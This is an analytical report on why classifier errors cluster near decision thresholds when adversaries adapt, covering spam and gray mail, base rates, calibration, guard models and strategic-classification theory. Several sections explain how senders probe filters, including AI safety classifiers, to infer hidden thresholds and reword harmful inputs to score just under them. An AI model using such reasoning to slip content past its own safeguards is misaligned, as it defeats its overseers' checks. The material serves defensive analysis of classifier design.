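# Why classifier errors concentrate among plausible, ambiguous inputs under adversarial pressure

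## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Spam filters, fraud detectors, content moderation systems and the safety classifiers around AI models all sort inputs into those to allow and those to block. People who want to get blocked material through have a reason to make it look legitimate. Many people therefore expect that once a classifier catches the obvious cases, most of its remaining errors will fall on plausible, ambiguous inputs that a careful person would also hesitate over. Whether this is true affects how a classifier should handle doubtful cases.

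Suppose a company that sells accounting software sends the same email about a discount to several thousand office managers. Some signed up for such offers and will be glad to get it, while others never asked for it and consider it junk. Such mail is called bulk or gray mail, and Microsoft's *What's the difference between junk email and bulk email in cloud organizations?* distinguishes it from spam, which nobody wants.

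A score is a number that a classifier gives an input, higher when the input looks more harmful. ("Harmful" here covers whatever the operator wants to keep out, including unwanted advertisements.) Microsoft's email filter, for example, gives each incoming message a "bulk complaint level" from 0 to 9. A 0 means that the message does not come from a bulk sender, 1 to 3 that the sender generates few complaints, 4 to 7 a mixed number, and 8 or 9 a high number. The administrator chooses a threshold, the score at or above which the filter blocks the message. Microsoft sets it at 7 by default and offers stricter presets at 6 and 5. A blocked message goes to the junk folder or, under the strictest preset, to quarantine.

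A false positive is a benign input that the classifier blocks, as when the discount offer goes to the junk folder of a manager who wanted it. A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier lets through. The invented figures below show how the threshold affects the number of each in an office that receives 600 wanted and 400 unwanted bulk messages a month.

| Threshold | Wanted messages blocked (false positives) | Unwanted messages let through (false negatives) |
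|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 220 |
| 6 | 60 | 140 |
| 5 | 120 | 80 |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 blocks 140 more unwanted messages, but also 100 more wanted ones. As long as some wanted messages score higher than some unwanted ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. A better classifier would change the numbers in the table, but the threshold only selects a row. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, makes the same point formally, that after training, the user of a classifier can choose only the threshold.

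The best row depends on how much harm each error does. For email, Fawcett argues in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a false positive is usually far worse, because a lost message may have been important, while an unwanted one causes only slight irritation. If a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative, the total harm to the office is 420 units at a threshold of 7 and 1,280 at a threshold of 5. If a false negative is ten times as harmful, the totals are 2,220 and 920, so the stricter threshold of 5 is better. The manual for SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter with its own scale of points, also recommends different thresholds for different uses. It describes the default of 5 as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider. It recommends against automatic deletion, but says that anyone who insists on it should delete only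 at 15 or above.

### When harmful inputs are rare

Forty percent of the office's mail was unwanted. In many other settings, only a tiny fraction of inputs are harmful. This fraction, called the base rate, strongly affects how much anyone can trust a flag.

An AI model might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A safety classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will catch 95 harmful requests, miss 5, and wrongly flag about 500 of the 999,900 benign ones. About 16% of its roughly 595 flags are correct. A person who reviews the flagged requests will find about five benign ones for every harmful one, even though the classifier is right about more than 99.9% of all requests.

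The false-positive rate in this example is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI developer Anthropic that flags 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes any correct flags, but when harmful requests are this rare, it is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate.

Sameni's formula for the share of flags that are right shows what drives the result:

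$$\text{share right} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\text{benign inputs}}{\text{harmful inputs}} \times \dfrac{\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{share of harmful inputs caught}}}$$

Benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. The classifier is 1,900 times more likely to flag a harmful request than a benign one (95% divided by 0.05%), but most of the requests it flags are still benign because this ratio is smaller than 9,999. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict rare violence, calculates how large the ratio must be. At a base rate of 1%, a tool must be about 99 times more likely to flag true cases than others for half of its flags to be correct. At the example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives 9,999.

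Catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 100 with the same 500 wrong flags, 17% of its flags would be correct instead of 16%. For half to be correct, the original classifier would have to cut its wrong flags from 500 to 95. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson also expects that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon learn to ignore them all.

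A much less accurate classifier can have the same 16% share of correct flags. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, in a population where 1% of essays are AI-written. Its false-positive rate is a hundred times that of the safety classifier, but AI-written essays are also a hundred times more common than the cases the safety classifier is meant to catch, so the two differences cancel. If half of all essays were AI-written, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases is therefore a poor predictor of the share of correct flags a reviewer will see. This is why *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-moderation service, also calculates that share at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

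### Calibration

Many classifiers report their score as a probability, or as a number that looks like one. Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the standard illustration, given in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), about 80% of the cases a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8 belong to the class in question. If a filter gives 100 emails a score of 0.8 and only 50 turn out to be unwanted, it is overconfident at that score.

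Good calibration is a property of groups of cases. As *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out, a model can give the same 70% to an easy case and a hard one and still be well calibrated on average. Calibration also doesn't make a classifier useful. In the example above, where 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a program that gave every request a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the harmful ones.

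Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set that is half harmful and half benign, and inputs scoring 0.8 are harmful four times out of five. That score is then four times as common among harmful inputs as among benign ones. In a stream where benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, the odds become 4 to 9,999, so a request scoring 0.8 is harmful about 0.04% of the time. Schnell similarly warns that when an AI-text detector displays "98% AI-generated", the percentage sign alone does not make the number a probability.

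When the score is a calibrated probability, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Call the probability of harm *p*. Blocking the input costs, on average, (1 − *p*) times the price of a false positive, and allowing it costs *p* times the price of a false negative. Blocking is the cheaper choice once

$$p \geq \frac{\text{cost of a false positive}}{\text{cost of a false positive} + \text{cost of a false negative}}$$

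If a lost email is ten times worse than an unwanted one, as Fawcett assumes, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If a missed harmful request is a thousand times worse than a refused benign one, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the operator should block many requests that are almost certainly innocent. Anthropic applies similar logic when it deliberately sets the safety classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to trigger on requests that are likely benign.

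### The adversarial setting and the claim

The arithmetic so far applies no matter who sends the inputs. A setting is adversarial when the people who send them gain from the classifier's errors and can change the inputs. Often they also learn which inputs got through. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a threshold, makes both kinds of error and works with a low base rate, but its setting isn't adversarial because tumours don't change shape to avoid detection.

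*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats an adversarial setting as a game in which the attacker's gain is usually the defender's loss. Most attackers want false negatives. A virus author, for example, wants the virus to pass. Some attackers want false positives, like an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and block them. This report's claim concerns attackers who want harmful inputs to pass.

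Their presence undermines an assumption behind most trained classifiers, that future inputs will resemble the training data. The 95% in the worked example was measured on one set of harmful requests. If the people making those requests start to word them differently, the figure can drop even though the classifier hasn't changed. Fawcett observes that spammers have a strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail.

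The expectation that errors will gather among ambiguous inputs rests on four premises:

1. Harmful and benign inputs overlap.
2. Changing an input costs the adversary something.
3. The adversary gets some feedback about what the classifier lets through.
4. The adversary therefore stops at the nearest acceptable input.

Together they imply that the harmful inputs that get through will score just below the threshold. To conclude that those inputs are also ambiguous to a human reader, we must also assume that the classifier's score roughly matches a well-informed person's judgment. Each of the four premises can fail.

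Class overlap occurs when harmful and benign cases are the same in all the information available to the classifier. The sales email is an extreme case, since the wanted and unwanted copies are identical. Overlap limits every classifier, because no method can recover information that the input does not contain. Schnell shows that when two sources are equally common, even an ideal detector has an error rate of half the overlap between them. But some harmful inputs don't resemble any benign one, such as a file that exactly matches a known virus. An adversary who must send that exact file cannot replace it with a more plausible version.

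*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard model of when an adversary will alter an input to get it accepted. One player publishes a classifier, and the other sees it and may alter an input before submitting it, with a penalty for each change. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. The second player finds the accepted input with the smallest penalty and switches to it if that penalty is less than 2. Otherwise, it submits the original input and is rejected. Some changes carry a large penalty because they defeat the adversary's purpose, such as removing the link from a spam message meant to spread a link to malware. But where software can produce endless reworded versions for almost nothing, an adversary has little reason to limit how much it disguises an input.

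The same model assumes that the adversary knows the classifier completely, which most real adversaries don't. Hardt and colleagues note that secrecy is still a weak protection, because outsiders can often work out the rules from the outcomes. A spammer can open an account with a mail provider and see where test messages land. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison posted in June 2026, Anthropic explained why it had at first hidden some of its safeguards from users: "Visible safeguards can be probed" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An adversary who has only one attempt, or who gets no feedback, has to guess where the threshold lies and, to be safe, may change the input much more than necessary.

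The last premise depends on the model's definition of "nearest" as easiest to reach. The easiest acceptable input to reach need not have a score close to the threshold. If a trivial change, such as an odd spelling or an unusual format, makes a classifier misread a plainly harmful message, the score may fall from very high to very low in a single step. The adversary's choice then fits the model, but the resulting error is far from the threshold, and a human reader would easily see that the message is harmful.

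## What makes an input ambiguous

The ambiguous region is the set of inputs that a well-informed person could not confidently call harmful or benign from the input alone. Model uncertainty is a classifier's own lack of confidence, which shows as a score near the threshold. The two can differ, because a classifier can misread an obviously harmful message or give a very high or very low score to a message that readers disagree about. Any test of whether errors concentrate among ambiguous inputs therefore has to specify which of the two it uses.

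Doubt about an input has several possible causes, and a good way to tell them apart is to ask what would remove it.

| Cause of doubt | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Class overlap | A customer asks a bank to send a large sum abroad today. A home buyer and a thief with a stolen password could both ask this. | More context |
| Disagreement | Everyone understands a joke about a religion, but some readers find it hateful and others harmless. | A ruling by whoever sets the policy |
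| Vagueness | A forum bans "advertising" without saying whether a member may offer a used bicycle for sale. | A clearer rule |
| Model uncertainty | A plain threat arrives in a dialect that the classifier rarely met in training. | More training data |

Each remedy addresses a different source of ambiguity. More training data won't help the bank identify who is typing, and a clearer rule about advertising won't help a classifier that can't read the dialect.

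### Class overlap and the lowest possible error

When classes overlap, the input lacks the fact that determines its correct label. That fact is usually the sender's intent. For example, a defender and an attacker might word a request to an AI model about biology or cybersecurity identically.

Suppose 100 messages look identical to a classifier and 30 of them are harmful. A fixed rule has to treat all 100 alike, so it makes 30 errors if it allows them and 70 if it blocks them. Blocking some of them at random doesn't help. A rule that blocks each message with probability *q* makes, on average, 30(1 − *q*) + 70*q* = 30 + 40*q* errors, which is lowest when *q* is zero.

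Statisticians use the term Bayes error for the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the information it has. Here it is 30%. For a whole stream of inputs, the calculation sorts them into groups that look identical, takes the smaller class in each group, and adds up the results:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \sum_x P(x)\,\min\big(p(x),\,1-p(x)\big)$$

*P*(*x*) is the share of all inputs that look like *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the share of those inputs that are harmful. Schnell's result for ideal AI-text detectors is a special case of this formula.

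More context can lower the minimum number of errors. Suppose the operator learns which of the 100 messages come from someone the recipient has written to before. Of these 60 messages, 5 are harmful, while 25 of the other 40 are harmful. The best rule now allows the 60 and blocks the 40. It lets through 5 harmful messages and blocks 15 harmless ones, making 20 errors instead of 30. The new fact reduces errors only if it changes the best decision for at least one group. If 20 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 were harmful, the best rule would still allow everything and make 30 errors.

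The Bayes error counts both kinds of error equally, but an operator may have good reason to weigh them differently. Once a false negative is more than 7/3 times as harmful as a false positive, blocking all 100 messages does less harm than allowing them all, even though it results in 70 errors instead of 30.

The Bayes error is hard to measure on real data because inputs rarely arrive in identical copies with a known answer for each, though bulk email is an exception.

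### Gray mail

*Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) introduced the term "gray mail" for messages that "could reasonably be considered either spam or good". It cites an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited commercial email from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider it spam.

Yih and two colleagues at Microsoft built four gray mail detectors using 800,000 messages that volunteers at Microsoft's Hotmail email service had labelled as spam or good. The first called a message gray if a spam filter estimated its probability of being spam at close to 50%. The second used ten filters, each trained on a separate part of the data, and looked for messages to which they gave different probabilities. The third learned from senders with a mixed record, treating everything they sent as gray. The fourth learned from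 campaigns, or batches of near-identical messages, that recipients had labelled differently. The researchers then sorted 418 other messages by hand, found 163 of them to be gray, and compared the detectors.

The detector that learned from campaigns was the most precise, except when the aim was to find nearly all the gray mail. Disagreement among ten filters consistently worked better than a single filter's uncertainty, and Yih and colleagues concluded that the single filter's uncertainty was not a reliable measure of gray mail. They suggest that an uncertain score may instead indicate spam that has fooled the filter. If so, a person would find some of the cases near a filter's threshold easy to classify.

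*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) measured how common gray mail was, meaning mail that some recipients call spam and others don't. It used 2.67 million Hotmail messages from April and May 2007, each labelled by its recipient. About 32% belonged to campaigns of at least five messages. Gray mail made up 21.2% of all messages if we count every campaign with a split verdict, and 8.1% if we count only campaigns that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam. The wider definition includes some campaigns split only by labelling mistakes, and both definitions miss campaigns too small for the method to detect.

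A filter that sees only the content must give every copy in a campaign the same label, so it errs least by following the majority. If 3 of 20 recipients call a message spam, the filter should deliver all 20 copies, which produces 3 false negatives. Chang and colleagues calculated that even this ideal filter would mislabel 1.54% of all the mail. The figure is doubtful, because the 41,068 errors behind it exactly match the number of campaigns in the data, but their count of gray mail implies a similar rate. Under the narrower definition, about 215,000 messages belonged to campaigns in which at least a fifth of recipients disagreed with the majority. The filter would therefore mislabel at least 43,000 messages, or 1.6% of the mail.

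Chang and colleagues replaced the labels in each campaign with the majority label, in the training data, the test data, or both. Changing the training labels barely improved the filter's results, but changing the test labels improved them a great deal, because disagreeing with outvoted recipients no longer counted as an error. So most of the errors on gray mail came from real differences between recipients, which more consistent training labels could not fix.

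Chang and colleagues improved the filter by adding one piece of context, the share of spam in each recipient's past mail, which in effect gave each recipient a separate threshold. They tested it on 1.9 million messages from senders with a mixed record. At a setting that blocked 10% of wanted mail, the filter that used only content caught 38.2% of the spam, and the one that also used the recipient's history caught 60.8%. Most users don't label all their mail, so the researchers also simulated people who report a fifth of the spam that reaches them. In that simulation, adding the history raised the share of spam caught only from about 37% to 43%.

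Gray mail is a case of class overlap if the filter is meant to give each recipient the mail that person wants. Each copy then has a correct label, but the filter lacks the information about the recipient needed to determine it. If the operator must instead make one decision for recipients who want different things, gray mail is a case of disagreement. Recipients who disagree with the decision still get mail they don't want or lose mail they want.

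Gray mail also exists without any adversary, since a shop has no need to disguise its newsletter. It may be a minority of the spam that filters miss. Chang and colleagues mention an internal study in which gray mail made up at least 9% of the spam that got past a filter set to block little wanted mail, though the true share could be considerably higher.

### Phishing, spam and wanted mail

Much stronger models still have trouble telling spam from wanted mail. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025, revised 2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, tested two language models on 23,100 emails of three kinds: phishing (messages that deceive people into giving up information or access), spam, and valid mail. They started from 3,300 real emails and had a language model write six variants of each, varying the length and whether the organisations named were real.

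The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier catches most of a class and is usually right when it flags something. The better model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 93.9 on phishing and 42.8 on spam when it saw only the subject and body. It mistook 33 phishing emails and 4,930 spam emails (about two-thirds of all the spam) for valid mail.

When Toth and colleagues added the sender's address, the links and the names of attachments, the phishing score rose to 95.8 while the share of spam caught fell from 29% to 25%. This is consistent with class overlap. A false sender address helps to expose a phishing email, but whether a conference invitation is spam depends on the recipient's interests, which none of the added details reveal. But the dataset's design probably exaggerates the contrast, because the instructions for generating variants allowed only deceptive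 or invented web domains in phishing emails, and allowed real company domains in both spam and valid mail.

The labels are also imperfect. Most of the original emails came from old public collections, and one "phishing" message that Toth and colleagues investigated was actually a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A low spam score therefore reflects a mixture of the models' mistakes, wrong labels, and recipients' unrecorded preferences.

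### Disputed cases and vague rules

Human raters can split on a case that is not ambiguous. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations between a chatbot and a user who was trying to provoke it. They fitted a short set of readable rules to predict each rater's ratings, then compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' ratings.

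Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others ran into a gap in the policy, which didn't say whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark. Judgments also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

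Better instructions would fix the misunderstanding, which was never ambiguity. A clearer policy would fill the gap, and a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should prevail. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the last two are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means taking a side. For example, adding the missing sentence about changing the subject also decides how to judge the flat-Earth conversation. Their fitted rules show only which features predict a rating, and a rater may have had other reasons.

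One way to find vague text is to check whether several judges interpret it differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, asked three AI models whether chatbot answers complied with the rules that OpenAI publishes for its own models. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three together scored 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles. The researchers had written the test cases to force a choice between two values, so ordinary requests would probably produce less disagreement.

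Clearer rules reduce this kind of disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "minimize harm", which might cover only physical harm or also harm to feelings and reputations. The researchers borrowed two remedies from law. They rewrote rules that judges read differently, and they told the judges which method of interpretation to use. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, each remedy made the judgments significantly more consistent. This result is evidence of less vagueness but not of greater accuracy, because consistent judges can still share a bad reading.

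A single label can also hide several rules. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) separated three reasons for calling a text unsafe: offensive wording, harmful intent, and instructions someone could follow. On a sample of 20,000 online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% of those the dataset's original, mixed label marked as unsafe. When asked only about intent, it caught 25%. The labels for the separate criteria came from another model's scores, so the figures are approximate, but models generally did worst when judging intent or practical usefulness instead of wording.

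Explicit rules don't guarantee correct decisions either. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of about 20 rules each and asked which rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. That fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy used an invented vocabulary. The scoring is strict, since a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would also get the full set right only 54% of the time. But vagueness probably doesn't explain the final drop, because the policies defined the invented terms.

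### The classifier's own doubt

*Shades of Gray*, a later study of email, defines "gray" differently from Yih and colleagues. It classes an email as gray if automated filters cannot clearly classify it, whether or not recipients would disagree about it. The two definitions would cover the same emails only if filters were uncertain about exactly the emails that recipients disagree about.

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested this on 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. The main model tested was a cheap commercial one that returns a probability instead of text. When a comment from the quarter that most divided the raters was paired with one from the rest, the model was less confident about the disputed comment only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For example, it was 96% sure that a sarcastic remark about someone's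 lack of a functioning brain was toxic, while 59% of raters thought so.

Classifiers built specifically to detect toxicity did better, scoring between 65% and 77% on a similar measure with a smaller set of 435 comments. Most had trained on comments from the same collection, which may have helped. Model uncertainty can therefore be anything from a fair guide to human disagreement to a useless one, so an operator has to check it against human ratings before relying on it.

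### Qwen3Guard's third label

A guard model is a language model trained to classify the requests another AI model receives or the answers it gives. Most guard models label content "safe" or "unsafe". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application's policy.

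Few of the 1.19 million training examples carried such a label, so the Qwen Team created it in several steps:

1. They split the data into two halves.
2. On one half they trained two models, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. The different mixes made one model strict and the other loose. (The report is inconsistent about which mix has which effect.)
3. Both models labelled the other half of the data. Where they gave conflicting answers, the example became "controversial".
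4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process, then used a larger model to clean up the labels.

An operator can then read "controversial" strictly, as unsafe, or loosely, as safe. The choice has a large effect on some tests. These are the F1 scores of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on sets of user requests:

| Test set | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
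| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |

The scores suggest that the people who labelled ToxicChat mostly allowed what Qwen3Guard calls controversial, while those who labelled Aegis mostly flagged it. On SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, the scores hardly change whether controversial inputs are counted as safe or unsafe. We would expect this pattern if the controversial label marked cases on which reasonable policies differ.

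The way the Qwen Team built the "controversial" label suggests a different interpretation. Changing the mix of training examples makes a classifier more or less willing to flag, much as changing its threshold does. The controversial cases are then roughly those that fall between a low threshold and a high one, so the label reflects model uncertainty. An input can fall in that range because people dispute it or because the models saw too few examples like it. A disputed input gets an ordinary label if both models are confident about it, rightly or wrongly.

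The benchmark scores don't show which of these interpretations is correct. In a comparison using a smaller model, the version without the third label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. The version with the label scored 80.9 and 90.9, but only with the loose reading on ToxicChat and the strict one on Aegis. Choosing the better reading for each test is much like choosing a threshold for each test, and the two-label model was scored without any such adjustment. If it could match those scores with an adjusted threshold, the third label would add convenience but no new information about ambiguity.

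A more direct test would compare the label with the judgments of many people. Evidence from a different system suggests they would only partly match. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of one model judge 1,000 comments, each with instructions to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The split in the copies' votes correlated with disagreement among human raters at 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.41 for a measure that also considered how similar the copies' written justifications were. Disagreement among the copies may help an operator choose which cases to send to a human reviewer, but even the better measure accounts for about 17% of the variation in human disagreement. Without human ratings, it is safer to read "controversial" as a sign of model uncertainty than as proof that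 people would disagree.

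## How filtering and evasion move errors towards the threshold

The harmful inputs that get past a filter can become mostly borderline even if no sender has learned to disguise them. When the developer fixes the filter's crude mistakes, the borderline ones remain and make up a larger share of a smaller total. This change in the mix of errors is called the selection effect. Adaptation, in which an adversary changes an input so that the classifier will let it through, also moves errors towards the threshold, but it increases their number.

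### A worked example

Suppose a filter scores inputs from 0 to 100. The 600 harmful inputs are spread evenly between 40 and 100, ten per point. Of the benign inputs, 300 are spread evenly between 40 and 60, fifteen per point, and the rest score below 40. With a threshold of 50, the filter lets through the 100 harmful inputs between 40 and 50 and blocks the 150 benign ones between 50 and 60. Suppose also that a person would hesitate over anything between 40 and 60 but would easily recognise the 400 inputs above 60 as harmful.

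An earlier version of the filter couldn't read text inside images. Half of the 400 obvious inputs arrived as images, so the filter gave them a score of 0 and let them through. It missed 300 harmful inputs in all, of which 100 were ambiguous. After the developer added image reading, the filter missed only the 100 ambiguous inputs. The ambiguous share of its misses rose from a third to 100%, although the same ambiguous inputs got through both times.

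Adversaries can respond to the filter by lowering their inputs' scores. A sender gains 20 if an input gets through and loses 1 for each point they lower its score. A sender whose input scores 65 loses a little over 15 by bringing it just under 50, and still comes out almost 5 ahead. A sender at 75 would lose more than 25, so it isn't worth trying. All 200 harmful inputs that started between 50 and 70 therefore move to just under 50, and 300 harmful inputs now get through. No harmful inputs remain between 50 and 70, so every input that the filter blocks between 50 and 60 is a false positive.

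The operator might lower the threshold to 40, since no harmful input originally scored below that. But the senders whose inputs started between 40 and 60 can alter them again to score just under 40. The filter still misses 200 harmful inputs, and it now blocks all 300 benign inputs above 40.

| Situation | Threshold | Harmful inputs let through | Benign inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter can't read images | 50 | 300 (100 of them ambiguous) | 150 |
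| Filter can read images | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Adversaries adapt | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| Threshold drops and adversaries adapt again | 40 | 200 | 300 |

Once adversaries adapt, moving the threshold from 50 to 40 prevents 100 misses and adds 150 false positives. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false positive.

Adaptation also changes the meaning of a score. If the 200 altered inputs all land between 49 and 50, that band contains 210 harmful inputs and 15 benign ones. Its harmful share rises from 40% to 93%, so a score that would normally indicate doubt becomes strong evidence of harm. An excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold is called bunching. Some of the altered inputs may still look plainly harmful to a reader.

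### Telling the two effects apart

The share of misses that are ambiguous doesn't show whether adversaries have adapted. If the altered inputs look ambiguous to a reader, that share is 100% both before and after adaptation. The operator needs to know the number of misses. Because the filter doesn't flag its own misses, people have to label a random sample of the inputs it let through to estimate that number.

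The operator must also compare the misses with the total number of harmful attempts. If harmful inputs tripled and nobody altered any, 300 would also get through, but 900 would score above 70 instead of 300. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, assume that the volume of bad inputs stays roughly constant in the short run. Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, study a setting where people respond to a classifier by deciding whether to take part. If a stricter filter drives some adversaries away, the number of misses can fall even while the remaining adversaries adapt.

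Another check is to run the new filter on inputs collected before its release, which nobody can have altered in response to it. Suppose it misses 100 of 600 harmful inputs from before the release and 300 of 600 from afterwards. The selection effect can't explain the difference, but an ordinary change in what people send might. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) distinguish such drift from adaptation, in which the change is "a function of the classifier itself".

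The most convincing test is therefore to change the classifier and see whether the inputs' scores shift with it. When the threshold in the example drops from 50 to 40, the inputs bunched just under 50 move to just under 40, and the range with no harmful inputs moves from 50–70 to 40–60. Drift is unlikely to produce that pattern. An operator could also run this test by giving randomly chosen groups of senders different thresholds, as long as the groups don't share what they learn.

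### The general model

The worked example follows the model by Hardt and colleagues, in which one player, called Jury, publishes a classifier and the other, called Contestant, alters inputs in response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move before a follower replies. For an original input *x*, Contestant submits the version *y* that gives the highest payoff after costs:

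$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,\big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big]$$

Here *f*(*y*) is 1 if the classifier accepts *y* and −1 if it rejects *y*, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of turning *x* into *y*. The gain from acceptance is therefore 2, which corresponds to 20 in the worked example. Jury's payoff is the share of inputs it classifies correctly, judged by what each input was before any changes, so accepting a disguised harmful input counts as an error.

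The solution is simplest when every state has a price that doesn't depend on how someone reaches it. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that favours applicants from homes with many books. For a family that owns 50 books, the cost of appearing to be a family with 100 is the price of 50 more. With costs like these, everyone close enough to the threshold crosses it, so the published threshold has the effect of a more lenient one:

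$$\text{effective threshold} = \text{published threshold} + \frac{\text{value of getting through}}{\text{cost per point}}$$

In the example, a published threshold of 50 lets through every harmful input that originally scored below 70. To divide the original inputs at a certain score, an operator should therefore publish a threshold 20 points lower. Jury can find the best threshold from labelled, unaltered examples by counting the errors each candidate would leave after everyone's best response. In a test on spam reviews, this method beat a standard classifier even when its cost estimates were rough. But when costs can take any form, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier can be computationally intractable.

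Lowering the threshold to anticipate evasion fully offsets it only if honest senders lower their scores too. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad. On the original scores, the best threshold is 60, which misses 200 harmful inputs and blocks no benign ones. The operator publishes a threshold of 40 instead. If every sender can lower a score by up to 20 points to get through, everyone who started below 60 does, and the filter makes the same 200 errors. If only adversaries lower their scores, the filter makes 500 errors, compared with 400 if the operator had published 60.

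The operator also can't choose a threshold just by replaying past inputs. After adversaries have adapted to a threshold of 50, every harmful input that gets through scores between 40 and 50. A replay with the threshold at 40 would predict no misses, but there would be 200 once adversaries adapted again. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) accounts for this. It studies an operator who meets senders one at a time and doesn't know how hard it is for them to change their inputs. It compares the operator's losses with those of the best fixed classifier in hindsight, allowing for how senders would have responded to that classifier.

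### How skill at gaming muddles a score

The example so far assumes that evasion takes every adversary the same effort. Suppose instead that lowering a score by one point takes half of them 1 unit of effort and the other half, who are less skilled, 2 units. With a threshold of 50, skilled senders can bring inputs down from as high as 70, but unskilled senders only from 60. Of the 100 harmful inputs that started between 60 and 70, the 50 from skilled senders get through and the 50 from unskilled senders don't. A skilled sender's input that started at 69 may now score just under 50, while an unskilled sender's input that started at 61 still scores 61. The final scores of these inputs separate skilled senders from unskilled ones and no longer follow the original order.

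In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyse this problem by giving each person two traits. The "natural action" is what the person would do if nobody were judging it, and "gaming ability" is how easily the person can improve on it. As the incentive to look good increases, behaviour becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. In the example, if getting through is worth 40 instead of 20, skilled senders can get through from as high as 90 and unskilled ones from as high as 70. Skill then determines the outcome for 200 inputs instead of 100. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. This could happen if several email providers adopted the same filter, making it more valuable to evade.

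What should a decision-maker do with a score that people can game? Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend relying on it less than the data seem to justify. Their model describes the observed score as

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where *η* is the natural action, *γ* is gaming ability, *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate, and *β* is the weight that the decision-maker gives it.

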